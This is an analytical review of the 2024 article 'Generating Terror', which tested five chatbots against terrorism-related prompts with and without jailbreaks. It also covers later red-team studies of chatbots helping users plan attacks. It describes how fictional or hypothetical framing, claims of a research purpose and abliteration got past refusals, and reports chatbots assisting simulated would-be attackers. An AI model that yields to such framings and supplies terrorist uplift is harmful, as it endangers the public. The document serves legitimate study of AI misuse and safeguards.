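# "Generating Terror" (2024): Gabriel Weimann and co-authors on terrorist use of generative AI

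## Terrorists' use of the internet and the first warnings about language models

*Generating Terror* (2024), by Weimann, Pack and colleagues, is an eight-page article on how terrorists might exploit generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing data. It appeared in January 2024, fourteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It argues that terrorists will probably take up generative AI because they have taken up each new online technology before it, and it reports a test of five chatbots in the summer of 2023.

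The article came out in the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Sentinel*, a monthly journal on terrorism. The Center is a research institution at the US Military Academy at West Point, but the journal is independent and its contributors' views are their own. All six authors had worked or trained at the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism (ICT) at Reichman University in Israel. Gabriel Weimann, the lead author, is a professor of communication at the university and a senior researcher at the institute. The Jerusalem Post wrote that he had worked with five interns, but the biographies at the end of the article describe only three of his co-authors as former interns: Rachel Sulciner, Joelle Scheinin and David Diaz. Alexander Pack was a researcher and project manager at ICT who also lectured on open-source intelligence, and Gal Rapaport was a researcher there.

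These chatbots run on large language models, generative AI systems that learn from text and answer requests in ordinary language. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), a report from the European Union's police agency, describes how OpenAI trained one in two phases. The model first learned to predict missing words in an enormous body of text. People then gave feedback on its answers, which steered it towards more useful ones. Developers also add safeguards, or guardrails, which are training, filters and rules meant to make the chatbot refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is text that a user enters to make the chatbot ignore those safeguards. By March 2023 OpenAI had blocked the best-known jailbreak for ChatGPT. New versions of it kept appearing, although Europol knew of none that worked when it finished the report.

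### Weimann's earlier work

Weimann began monitoring terrorist websites around 1998. That year, about half of the thirty groups on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations had a site, and by 2000 virtually all terrorist groups had one. These figures come from *How Modern Terrorism Uses the Internet*, which he wrote in March 2004 for the United States Institute of Peace, a federally funded body in Washington. In it, Weimann identified eight uses of the internet, including psychological warfare, recruitment, networking and fundraising. He complained that policymakers, journalists and academics had focused on cyberterrorism, which he thought overrated, and had "largely ignored" what terrorists did online every day.

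Nine months later, Weimann (2004) took up the overrated threat itself in *Cyberterrorism*. Following the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, he defined the word strictly as an unlawful attack on computers, for political or social ends, that results in violence or at least does enough harm to generate fear. Nobody had recorded a case that met this definition. US troops in Afghanistan had found Al-Qa`ida laptops containing engineering software and electronic models of a dam, but the owners seemed to have used the internet to communicate and to coordinate physical attacks. After a war game in 2002, officials estimated that terrorists would need $200 million, a state's intelligence service and five years of preparation to stage a "digital Pearl Harbor". A much-repeated story that a twelve-year-old hacker had nearly opened an Arizona dam turned out to be largely apocryphal.

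Weimann thought the fear of cyberterrorism had some basis. In a 1997 exercise, thirty-five hackers working for the US National Security Agency had entered dozens of critical Pentagon systems with software that anyone could download. Following Denning, he distinguished whether vulnerable targets exist from whether anybody has both the ability and the wish to attack them. He concluded that such targets exist, but found little evidence of anyone both able and willing to attack them. He therefore judged the current threat exaggerated, though he expected it to grow as a more computer-literate generation of terrorists came of age.

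The same report bluntly describes who gained from the alarm. Technology companies wanted federal grants after the dot-com crash, security consultants wanted clients, and some politicians wanted an issue. Journalists extrapolated from what a sixteen-year-old could do to what a rich terrorist group could do. This list is also useful when reading about chatbots.

Weimann's book *Terror on the Internet* brought this conclusion to a wider audience. (His 2008 biographical note dates the book to April 2006; the 2024 article gives 2005.) IT World Canada's review, *Terrorism on the Net*, presented the conclusion as reassuring for computer security staff. It reported that after years of study Weimann knew of no successful cyberterrorist attack, and that the internet's real opportunities for terrorists lay elsewhere.

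He set out those opportunities for one organisation in *Al-Qa`ida's Extensive Use of the Internet*, published in January 2008 in the second issue of the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Sentinel*. Al-Qa`ida launched its first website in the late 1990s, registering it in Singapore and running it from servers in Malaysia and Texas. After American officials had it removed, the operators changed its name and address every few days. When they lost the domain in 2002, they hid the site inside other people's websites until it was discovered. By 2008 Weimann counted about 5,600 al-Qa`ida sites, with 900 more appearing each year. He divided their uses into communicative ones (threats, propaganda, contact between cells) and operational ones (training manuals, research on targets, fundraising), and the debate about AI is still organised around this division.

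The 2008 article also gives a reason for this activity. Al-Qa`ida had lost Afghanistan as a place to train and meet, so it moved much of that work online. According to the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's summary of a later study by Weimann, *The Dead Drops of Online Terrorism*, extremists changed tactics and moved elsewhere in response to governments stepping up their countermeasures online. In both cases, terrorists adopted a technology to replace something they had lost.

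### Generative AI as the next stage

"Generating Terror" (2024) covers this history in one paragraph. Terrorists built websites in the late 1990s, then moved on to Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Instagram and TikTok, and more recently to encrypted messaging apps such as Telegram and TamTam. They also use anonymous cloud storage and the dark web, which users can reach only through special software that hides who they are. Weimann and colleagues cite *Terror on the Internet* and its 2015 successor, *Terror in Cyberspace*, as sources for this pattern. Their paragraph wrongly lists TikTok again among the encrypted messaging apps, and the sentence they quote on terrorists "adopting these new technologies" comes from a 2007 article, written some years before Telegram existed.

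"Generating Terror" also omits the reasons for adoption. It argues from terrorists' past adaptability that they will adopt generative AI too. It notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million active users within two months and takes requests in natural language, so people with little technical knowledge can use it. These are good reasons to think terrorists will try it, but weaker grounds for expecting it to matter much, as Weimann's own 2004 report shows. That report listed five attractions of cyberterrorism: it was cheap, anonymous and possible from a distance, it offered countless targets, and it could reach a large public. Yet terrorists had not carried out a single such attack by then.

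"Generating Terror" opens with a quotation from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which it dates to a congressional hearing on 16 May 2023. Only part of the quotation comes from that hearing. Altman did tell senators that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm, and that the technology could "go quite wrong". But the first sentence of the quotation, which ranks AI with nuclear warfare and pandemics as a threat to human survival, is almost certainly not from the hearing. It echoes a public statement on the risk of extinction that Altman and other technologists signed two weeks later, and the article took the whole passage from a *Fortune* story of 30 May about that statement. Combining the two doesn't weaken the article's argument, but it makes Altman's testimony sound much more apocalyptic than it was.

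### The warnings the article builds on

The oldest of these warnings concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI released more than two years before ChatGPT. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, examined it at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, with research access from OpenAI. Their center had already worked with its predecessor, GPT-2, which needed ten to twelve hours of extra training on the manifestos of mass killers to imitate them convincingly. After that training, everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few short examples to continue conversations in the style of a neo-Nazi forum, answer questions as a believer in a conspiracy theory would, and write antisemitic comments in Russian. To avoid cherry-picking, the researchers took their sample outputs from the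 first or second attempt at each request.

They compared the output with features that earlier research had linked to online radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. They made this comparison themselves, without outside readers, and recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe such text. Their study is therefore good evidence that GPT-3 could produce extremist writing cheaply, but much weaker evidence that the writing would radicalise anybody.

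Weimann and colleagues summarise the result as a "significant risk for large-scale online radicalization and recruitment", but they leave out a condition in the original sentence. McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventive measures strong and saw the significant risk in unregulated copies of the technology, which other people might build and run without safeguards. The omission matters because the five chatbots in the 2024 article were all services that companies ran under their own rules. The nearest modern equivalent to the copies that worried McGuffie and Newhouse is open-weight models, which their makers publish as files that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter.

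Europol's report rests on workshops in which the agency's specialists, including counterterrorism staff, tried out criminal uses of ChatGPT. They began with GPT-3.5, then checked again when OpenAI released GPT-4 and found that every use still worked. A short passage on terrorism covers gathering information, for example about financing, and producing propaganda quickly and in quantity. Europol conceded that everything ChatGPT supplied was already freely available on the internet. Its experts saw the danger in convenience, because a user who can ask follow-up questions gets specific steps and understands them sooner. Researchers now call this uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary public sources such as web search. Europol asserted that some uplift existed but did not measure it. "Generating Terror" cites the report on impersonation, social engineering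 and malicious code, but mentions neither the terrorism passage nor the concession. It also dates the report to April 2023, though the report came out at the end of March, as eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* confirms.

Two more sources date from August 2023. ActiveFence, a company that sells protection against harmful content and now trades as Alice, tested six language models with more than 20,000 risky prompts in seven languages. The prompts covered child exploitation, hate speech, self-harm and misinformation, but terrorism was not a category. Weimann and colleagues quote the firm's warning that unsafe models are a "reputational risk for businesses", though the firm has a commercial interest in saying so. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, did address terrorism. In a position statement, the regulator warned that extremists could use generative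 AI to finance terrorism, commit fraud and cybercrime, and target particular people with propaganda and recruitment.

The work closest to the article's subject came from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which large technology companies set up to keep terrorists off their platforms. Its Red Team Working Group brought together experts from technology firms, civil society and government to look about two years ahead. They considered five technologies: generative AI, social media, decentralised networks, end-to-end encryption and 3D printing (Thorley, 2023, *GIFCT Red Team Working Group*). The volume on generative AI is *Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism* (Engler, 2023). The group's conclusions were forecasts, so their value depends on the experts' judgement.

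Directly after citing it, Weimann and colleagues list five potential uses of AI by extremist groups, without a separate reference for any of them:

- propaganda, which AI can help to write and distribute faster
- interactive recruitment, by chatbots that adapt their message to the person they are talking to
- automated attacks, for example with drones or other autonomous vehicles
- social media exploitation, meaning the manipulation of platforms to spread propaganda and win followers
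- cyber attacks

The list is untidy because social media exploitation overlaps heavily with propaganda, while drones and autonomous vehicles depend mostly on other kinds of AI, about which a test of chatbots can reveal little. The list also includes cyber attacks, a threat Weimann had found exaggerated twenty years earlier. He may well have had good reason to change his mind, since a model that writes code lowers the skill an attacker needs, but "Generating Terror" does not revisit his earlier conclusion.

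### How empty was the field?

According to Weimann and colleagues, researchers on AI and terrorism had mostly studied how AI could help governments and had given "very little attention" to what terrorists could do with it. Weimann had made a similar complaint in 2004 about terrorists' everyday uses of the internet. David Wells, writing for the Middle East Institute in March 2024, also thought that few people had looked closely at the risks of terrorist use of generative AI.

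The claim is probably fair as a remark about proportions, but it goes too far if it means that hardly anyone had started. The article's own footnotes count against that reading. Besides Engler and the Middlebury study, they cite *Potential Risks of ChatGPT* (Esmailzadeh, 2023), an April journal article on what ChatGPT means for counterterrorism. "Generating Terror" uses it only to support a general remark on cyberattacks and espionage. It also cites a 2021 United Nations report on fighting terrorism online with AI, but not *Algorithms and Terrorism*, which the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism published the same year on the malicious use of AI by terrorists, the side of the subject that "Generating Terror" describes as neglected.

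"Generating Terror" also omits other work. In June 2023 its authors' own institute published Eshed (2023) in *Chatbot*. Eshed, a retired colonel, warned that criminal or ideological actors might develop more dangerous tools from the technology, though he also thought it could be very useful to intelligence services. In September Bunker and Bunker (2023) published a research note on ChatGPT's usefulness for terrorism, which also covered jailbreaks. In November Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremist material online, reported that it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. It had also found a guide, from a group that supports the Islamic State, to using ChatGPT without giving oneself away. The November date does not quite excuse leaving this report out, since the paper mentions a European Union agreement of December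 2023.

The most awkward omission from the footnotes is Miron Lakomy's *Artificial Intelligence as a Terrorism Enabler* (2023), published in *Studies in Conflict & Terrorism*. In the first half of 2023, Lakomy tested whether chatbots and image generators would produce propaganda, lead a user to terrorist content or supply terrorist know-how. In June and July he repeated the requests that had given the most worrying results. ChatGPT now issued security warnings in response to requests about explosives that it had answered in March, but its answers on cyber security and avoiding the police had hardly changed. Lakomy had thus tested chatbots for terrorist use, and seen one company's safeguards improve, before Weimann's team started collecting data in July. The team could still add a larger sample of 2,250 replies from five chatbots, with and without jailbreaks.

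## The article of January 2024: its argument and its test of five chatbots

According to "Generating Terror", large language models could help terrorists learn, plan and spread their message with "greater efficiency, accuracy, and impact than ever before". In the *CTC Sentinel* (2024), Weimann and colleagues present this as a possibility, and they call their article an early exploration of it. They never lay the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

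1. Terrorists adopt new online tools. The evidence is their past record.
2. Chatbots are cheap and easy to use. The evidence is the example of ChatGPT.
3. Chatbots' safeguards often fail. The evidence is the team's own test.
4. Companies and governments should therefore act before terrorists learn to exploit chatbots well.

The test therefore supports only the claim about safeguards. The article's conclusion also depends on the assumption, which it hardly discusses, that a terrorist who got past the safeguards would receive something useful. If that assumption is wrong, a failed safeguard does little more than embarrass the company.

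The team wanted to know two things: which requests get past a chatbot's safety measures, and how much jailbreaks help.

### How the team built the test

The researchers first searched forums, discussion boards and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found 49 different jailbreaks. They entered each one into the chatbots and recorded whether the chatbot followed it, refused it or gave no response. Then they narrowed the collection to the jailbreaks a terrorist would be most likely to use, assuming a terrorist would want something short and quick to find. That assumption fits an impatient amateur better than a skilled attacker. They timed their own searches to judge how easy each jailbreak was to find. The average length was 26 lines, so they counted anything of 25 lines or fewer as short. Eight jailbreaks met both conditions.

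Next came the requests. Drawing on earlier literature, including the Middlebury study of GPT-3 and a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others, the team defined five categories:

- polarising or emotional content, which could divide people or stir up their feelings
- disinformation or misinformation, which could spread falsehoods
- recruitment, which could bring in members or support
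- tactical learning, meaning the knowledge and skills a terrorist might want
- attack planning, meaning preparation for particular attacks

These categories don't match the article's list of five potential uses, since the test leaves out cyber attacks and drones. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge in a note that terrorists could also use AI in other ways.

For each category the researchers wrote fourteen prompts, seven direct and seven indirect. A direct prompt asks openly for help, while an indirect prompt asks for the same help within a story or a hypothetical case. That made seventy prompts, more than they had the resources to test, so they kept one of each kind per category. To choose them, they tried all the indirect prompts on the five chatbots, discarded those that drew no response, picked at random from the rest, and added the corresponding direct prompt. (This gave the indirect prompts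 a head start, since only they had to pass a trial first.)

The five services were ChatGPT 4, the older ChatGPT 3.5, Google's Bard, Nova and Perplexity. Newsfile Corp.'s press release *AI Chatbot App Nova Reaches 1 Million Users Two Weeks After Launch* (2023) describes Nova as a ChatGPT client, an app through which people use OpenAI's technology on their phones. The Turkish company HubX built it for people who did not know how to get good results from ChatGPT, and supplied a library of ready-made prompts. Perplexity is a search tool. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI powered by GPT-4 is a free and better search companion*, its basic version was free, and its Copilot mode used GPT-4 to ask clarifying questions, run several searches and summarise the results. Heavy users of Copilot paid $20 a month.

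Weimann and colleagues state that Nova and Perplexity both ran on GPT-4 at the time. Perplexity added a second model, Claude 2, in August 2023, but the researchers did not switch it on. They deliberately included these two services because, if three services use the same underlying model and still respond differently, the difference may come from the rules each company adds.

The team collected its data over four weeks in July and August 2023. Every prompt went to every chatbot five times with each jailbreak, and five times without one:

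- with a jailbreak: 10 prompts × 8 jailbreaks × 5 chatbots × 5 repetitions = 2,000 replies
- without a jailbreak: 10 prompts × 5 chatbots × 5 repetitions = 250 replies

The repetitions are useful because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. The researchers divided the prompts equally among themselves and opened several accounts under invented names. They started each run in a new session with no history, so that earlier replies could not affect later ones.

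### What counted as success

The researchers sorted the replies into three groups: non-responsive, responsive but not relevant, and both responsive and relevant. Only the third group counted as successes. A typical non-responsive reply was a short apology and a refusal. When asked how to treat a wound, one chatbot urged the user to get medical help. The researchers classed this reply as responsive but not relevant because it did not answer the question.

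Weimann and colleagues write that an answer could count as a success "regardless of the level of specificity". Some successful answers were detailed, such as Perplexity's guidance on raising money for the Islamic State, which included wording for social media. Others offered only general advice. The researchers don't report how many fell into each group, and they leave finer distinctions to future research.

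### Results

Half of the replies were successes. Of the other 1,121, the team classed 1,065 as non-responsive and 56 as responsive but not relevant. Because irrelevant answers were rare, the success rate nearly equals the share of requests the chatbots did not refuse.

| | Replies | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 2,250 | 1,129 | 50% |
| Perplexity | 450 | 338 | 75% |
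| Nova | 450 | 244 | 54% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 450 | 239 | 53% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 450 | 169 | 38% |
| Bard | 450 | 139 | 31% |
| Direct prompts | 1,125 | 397 | 35% |
| Indirect prompts | 1,125 | 732 | 65% |

The services differed widely. Perplexity gave a relevant answer about twice as often as ChatGPT 4, although both ran on the same model, according to the article. Weimann and colleagues suggest that such gaps reflect different platform standards. That is plausible, though Perplexity was also a search engine, and Nova's rate was almost the same as that of ChatGPT 3.5, a model it supposedly did not use. They worry that malicious users will find and use the most permissive service. This concern seems right whatever the cause of the gaps, because a user blocked by one company's strict rules can quickly switch to another app.

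Indirect prompts succeeded almost twice as often as direct ones. The team concluded that the chatbots had significant difficulty limiting harmful answers to requests framed as fiction or hypothetical cases. It also called the 35% success rate for direct prompts "still-startling", since these asked for help openly.

The article's most informative comparison breaks the results down by category, with and without a jailbreak:

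| Category | With a jailbreak | Without a jailbreak | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising or emotional content | 88% | 80% | 87% |
| Tactical learning | 59% | 74% | 61% |
| Disinformation or misinformation | 55% | 33% | 52% |
| Attack planning | 28% | 44% | 30% |
| Recruitment | 22% | 10% | 21% |
| All categories | 50% | 49% | 50% |

Each category has 400 replies with a jailbreak but only fifty without one, so the 10% for recruitment is five replies. The 33% for disinformation must be an error, because 33% of fifty replies is 16.5. The article's totals imply eighteen successes, or 36%, and the correction does not affect the argument.

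Weimann and colleagues explain the ranking mostly by vocabulary. Requests for polarising content, tactical knowledge and disinformation generally lacked words that a company might flag, such as the name of a terrorist group, and the chatbots answered most of them. The recruitment prompts did contain such a name, and the chatbots answered those least often. Attack planning doesn't fit this explanation well. Its prompts also contained obvious warning words, and the researchers had not expected the chatbots to answer as many as 30% of them. Without a jailbreak, the chatbots answered these prompts even more often, and more often than the disinformation prompts, which contained no such words. The team did not test the same request with and without the suspicious words, so although vocabulary may well matter, the explanation remains a guess.

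Jailbreaks barely changed the overall success rate, raising it from 48.8% to 50.4%, because gains in some categories nearly cancelled out losses in others. They helped with recruitment, disinformation and polarising content, but lowered the success rate by about fifteen percentage points each for attack planning and tactical learning, the two practical categories.

Weimann and colleagues infer that jailbreaks may matter less than online communities have suggested, but they leave the reversal in the practical categories unexplained. The chatbots may have detected some well-known jailbreaks and refused the whole message, including requests they would otherwise have answered. The inference about jailbreaks is reasonable for short, easily found ones in the summer of 2023, but it is hard to extend further. The article cites a July 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others in support, but that paper concerns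 attacks that a computer program generates, and Weimann's team tested none of those.

### How the press reported the figures

In its coverage of the study, The Jerusalem Post explained that success meant a responsive and relevant answer. But it used a request for bomb-making instructions as its example, and wrote that the researchers had breached the safeguards and obtained the information. "Generating Terror" describes no such request.

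The Media Line's *AI Tested as a Funding Platform for Terrorist Agenda* reported that the researchers got around the safety measures about half the time. The study's definition of success does not support a claim that strong, since a chatbot can give a relevant answer to a harmless question without any safeguard failing. The report also listed more efficient cyberattacks among the study's findings, although none of the prompt categories covered them. It misinterpreted the 87% as well, saying that "emotionally charged prompts" were the best at getting past the safeguards, and Miri Eisin, the managing director of the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism, said in it that personal or emotional messages escape monitoring. In the January 2024 article, the category refers to what the user asks the chatbot to produce, and the researchers did not test whether pleading with a chatbot works.

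Weimann told The Media Line that the study was "one of the most alarming" of his career, and that there was now evidence of terrorist groups using some of these platforms very well. The test provides no evidence of that, because the researchers entered every prompt themselves. The material that Tech Against Terrorism had archived two months earlier is much better evidence of actual use, though mostly for propaganda.

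### Limitations and notice to the companies

Weimann and colleagues state three limitations. One is that the models change, so a later researcher who repeated the test might get different answers. They attribute this partly to the models' capacity to learn as they process new information. This is imprecise, because a chatbot's underlying model stays the same until its developer updates it. But developers do update their models, and a chatbot that searches the web will find different pages from one month to the next.

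This limitation soon became serious. On 8 February 2024, within weeks of the article's publication, Google renamed Bard as Gemini and launched a paid version with a larger model (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o on 30 April 2025, according to *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, a thread on the company's community forum. One participant there wrote that a variant called GPT-4 Turbo had already replaced the original GPT-4 in ChatGPT by November 2023. If so, one of the five chatbots had changed before the article appeared. The rates describe five services in one summer, and nobody can now check them by repeating the test on the same products.

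The second limitation is the small sample. Weimann and colleagues had the resources to test only ten prompts, eight jailbreaks and five services, and they accept that the results cannot represent all language models or everything a user might ask. They still describe the sample as "generally representative" of the methods terrorists may use, but offer no data on what terrorists type into chatbots.

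Their third limitation is that they tested only in English. Terrorism is a worldwide problem, and safeguards may be weaker in other languages, so they suggest that others repeat the test in two or more languages.

The article includes some of the prompts and answers, and the team warns in a note that readers could use its contents to exploit weaknesses in public chatbots. To reduce that risk, the team sent a copy to the companies behind the five chatbots more than two weeks before publication and offered to discuss any concerns. The note mentions no earlier contact, although the team had finished collecting the chatbots' replies in August. Many of the companies never responded, according to The Media Line. The article doesn't say whether any of them changed a safeguard as a result.

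### Recommendations

"Generating Terror" makes only general recommendations. It calls on developers and governments to monitor and anticipate misuse, on the whole industry to respond together, and on everyone concerned to review even the most sophisticated methods of content moderation. It also calls for technology companies, academia and the security services to cooperate more closely, so that they become more aware of the danger and build better protections. It proposes no particular safeguard, standard or law, although The Jerusalem Post quoted Weimann as saying that the study offers "actionable recommendations" to governments, security agencies and platform operators on how to strengthen their defences.

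Some of the article's recommendations follow from its test. The case for an industry-wide response is a good one, based on the gap between Perplexity and Bard. Weimann and colleagues also warn that blocking jailbreaks will not be enough, since the chatbots answered about as often without them. This is probably the article's most useful point for a company deciding where to spend its effort. The call for closer cooperation is sensible, but it is not based on the test data.

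Weimann told The Media Line that AI companies follow the bottom line, so regulators will have to protect the public. "Generating Terror" is more diplomatic. It quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's assurance that the company is always working to make its models safer, calls such statements heartening, and adds that it is unclear whether the rest of the industry feels the same way.

The article cites President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's agreement on its AI Act, both from late 2023, as signs that governments were beginning to act. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations for providers of general-purpose models, the kind on which chatbots run, already apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.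 Its rules for high-risk systems will take effect later, on a timetable that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed in May 2026 to revise.

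## What the test can show, and how later tests compare

Weimann and colleagues published most of their counts, so anyone can recalculate the results and check how well they support each conclusion. The rates and intervals below are recalculated from those counts and do not appear in the article.

### What the 50% measures

The 50% success rate counts any relevant answer, harmful or not, and some of the prompts were innocuous. The article's example of a tactical learning prompt is a question about first aid for a gunshot wound. Each category had only one direct prompt, and each prompt went to the chatbots 225 times, so this question appears to account for a tenth of all the replies. A terrorist might want the answer, but so might a hunter far from a hospital, and a chatbot that gives it hasn't obviously failed. Another direct prompt asked about the scapegoating of terrorists, which seems more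 like an academic question.

The two highest-scoring categories, polarising content and tactical learning, accounted for 664 of the 1,129 successes. Without them the rate falls to 465 of 1,350, or 34%, so the result depends heavily on the mix of questions. The lower figure is no more correct than the original, because dropping the highest scores lowers any average and polarising propaganda can do real damage. Even the 34% includes vague answers as well as detailed ones, so the share of replies that would have helped a terrorist could be much lower.

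The team also didn't compare the answers with the results of a web search. Europol had already acknowledged that everything ChatGPT supplied was on the internet, so only that comparison could have shown whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would. The test therefore measures how willing the chatbots were to answer.

The researchers, who all had ties to a counter-terrorism institute with a professional interest in finding a threat, sorted the replies themselves. The article reports no check on whether two of them would have sorted the same reply the same way. They would be most likely to disagree about replies in which a chatbot warns the user and then answers anyway. If such replies were common in 2023, inconsistent sorting could have moved the success rate by several percentage points.

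### Indirect prompts and jailbreaks

Indirect prompts succeeded 65% of the time and direct prompts 35%, but the team had screened its 35 indirect drafts for whether they got a response and had not screened the direct prompts. A fair comparison would screen both kinds or neither. The article doesn't report how many drafts the team dropped, so readers can't calculate the effect of the screening. If the dropped drafts would have scored zero in the main test and the others would have averaged 65%, the team would have had to drop 16 of the 35 for screening to explain the whole gap. That seems a lot, so some of the gap is probably real.

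The direct and indirect prompts in each pair should ask for the same help, but the article's examples for attack planning do not. The direct prompt concerns a suicide bombing, while the indirect one asks, supposedly for a news report, how an attacker carried out a vehicle ramming in Tel Aviv. With five prompts of each type, one unusual prompt can change either rate by up to 20 percentage points.

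The jailbreak comparison is weaker still. Jailbreaks raised the success rate by about 1.5 points, but the team made only 250 runs without one. If every reply were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +8 points, so jailbreaks could have lowered the success rate slightly, made no difference or raised it modestly. But the replies are not independent, because the team used the same ten prompts repeatedly. A rougher calculation, which treats the five categories as a small sample of what a terrorist might ask, gives an interval of about −18 to +21 points.

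Individual categories also showed larger gains and losses than the small average. Weimann and colleagues recorded which jailbreak they used in each run, but they published only the combined result for all eight. An attacker can try several jailbreaks until one works, rather than relying on an average one. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that jailbreaks matter less than their users think.

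### Three products on one model

The differences between chatbots may be the most informative result. Every chatbot received the same prompts and jailbreaks the same number of times, so an innocuous question or a generous definition of success affects all of them. The differences are also too large to be due to chance. Perplexity's success rate was 38 points higher than ChatGPT 4's, and Nova's was 17 points higher than ChatGPT 4's, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way if the replies were independent.

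"Generating Terror" reports that ChatGPT 4, Nova and Perplexity all ran on GPT-4, yet they scored 38%, 54% and 75%. If they did all run on GPT-4, the model alone cannot explain the differences, and the most likely cause is what each company built around it. A company using someone else's model can give it standing instructions, filter requests and answers, or supply web pages for it to summarise. OpenAI could therefore test GPT-4 thoroughly and still not know how safe another company's app would be.

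This inference calls for caution because the article offers no technical check of which model produced each reply, and an app's developer can switch models without telling users. Nova's close match with ChatGPT 3.5 raises that possibility. Even if all three products used GPT-4, they may have used different versions. Perplexity also searched the web, and may have given more relevant answers because it found relevant pages, regardless of its safeguards. The team could have settled much of this by sending the same prompts directly to GPT-4 through OpenAI's developer interface.

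### Later tests

Newer models have replaced the versions that Weimann's team tested, so evidence about current chatbots has to come from later work.

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten popular chatbots. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* adds that the fictional boys lived in the United States and Ireland. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that the researchers ran hundreds of tests on the chatbots' default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025.

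Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives rates of 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than not, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, in 76% of its replies.

This design avoids one weakness of the 2023 test because the fictional users dropped hints about their intentions, such as racist remarks, so a chatbot ought to refuse questions that would be harmless from anyone else. But the testers counted help that a search engine could also have given. ChatGPT, for example, supplied campus maps of a high school to a user interested in school violence. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the results as eyebrow-raising but apparently limited in scope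 and statistical rigour.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate cites the report's findings in its petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, and argues there that companies already have the necessary safeguards but put speed and profit first. The group benefits from an alarming result, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity does suggest that some companies' chatbots could refuse more than they do.

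Tech Against Terrorism measured uplift directly in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, published on 1 July 2026. It collected nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, using single questions in English with no jailbreaks or second attempts. For each request, it ran equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then graded how much further the model's answer went. About a third of the replies gave usable help beyond the search results. Uplift is the right thing to measure, but the result depends on the quality of the searches, since a poor search would make a model look more dangerous.

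Full refusals made up 57% of the replies. Another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, a kind of reply that the 2023 categories handled badly. Other people had already modified two of the open-weight models through abliteration, a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse. These two complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which lowered the average refusal rate. If each model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 refused outright about 61% of the time. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, so the average does not describe what a typical ChatGPT user would encounter.

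The organisation also varied the stated purpose of its requests while leaving their technical content unchanged. Compliance was 17% when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. This is a much cleaner comparison than the mismatched pairs of 2023, and the difference is in the same direction. DW, the German broadcaster, confused two measures when it reported that the research framing raised the share of usable answers from 32% to 42%. The 32% is the rate of uplift across all requests, while the 42% is the rate of compliance when the user claimed to be doing research.

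In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism followed with a test of more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100. This standard is reasonably strict, since one good answer may be all an attacker needs, but a model can fail it while refusing nearly everything. A model that had a 1% chance of answering each such request would have a 63% chance of failing a test with a hundred of them. Every abliterated model failed, so the overall failure rate also depends on how many of those the organisation included.

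The most striking result of the October round came from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that scored 97 in its standard version and about 3 after abliteration, according to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026). This comparison is better controlled than the 2023 one between ChatGPT 4, Nova and Perplexity, because the testers knew which model they had and what had changed. However, it tests refusals trained into the model, while the 2023 comparison tested whatever companies had added around the model. The score also measures willingness to help, and a small model that agrees to everything may still give bad advice. Meta responded that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal or malicious use.

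Tech Against Terrorism paid for the July benchmark itself, but it has a stake in the result. It wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category before they release a model, and it offers to help them build its own list of misuses into that testing. Worse results strengthen the case for hiring or consulting people like its staff. It has published its definition of failure and its ranking of models, so developers have specific claims they can dispute.

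The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four chatbots by usage and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO labelled the results A to D, so readers of its summary can't tell which chatbot produced which plan.

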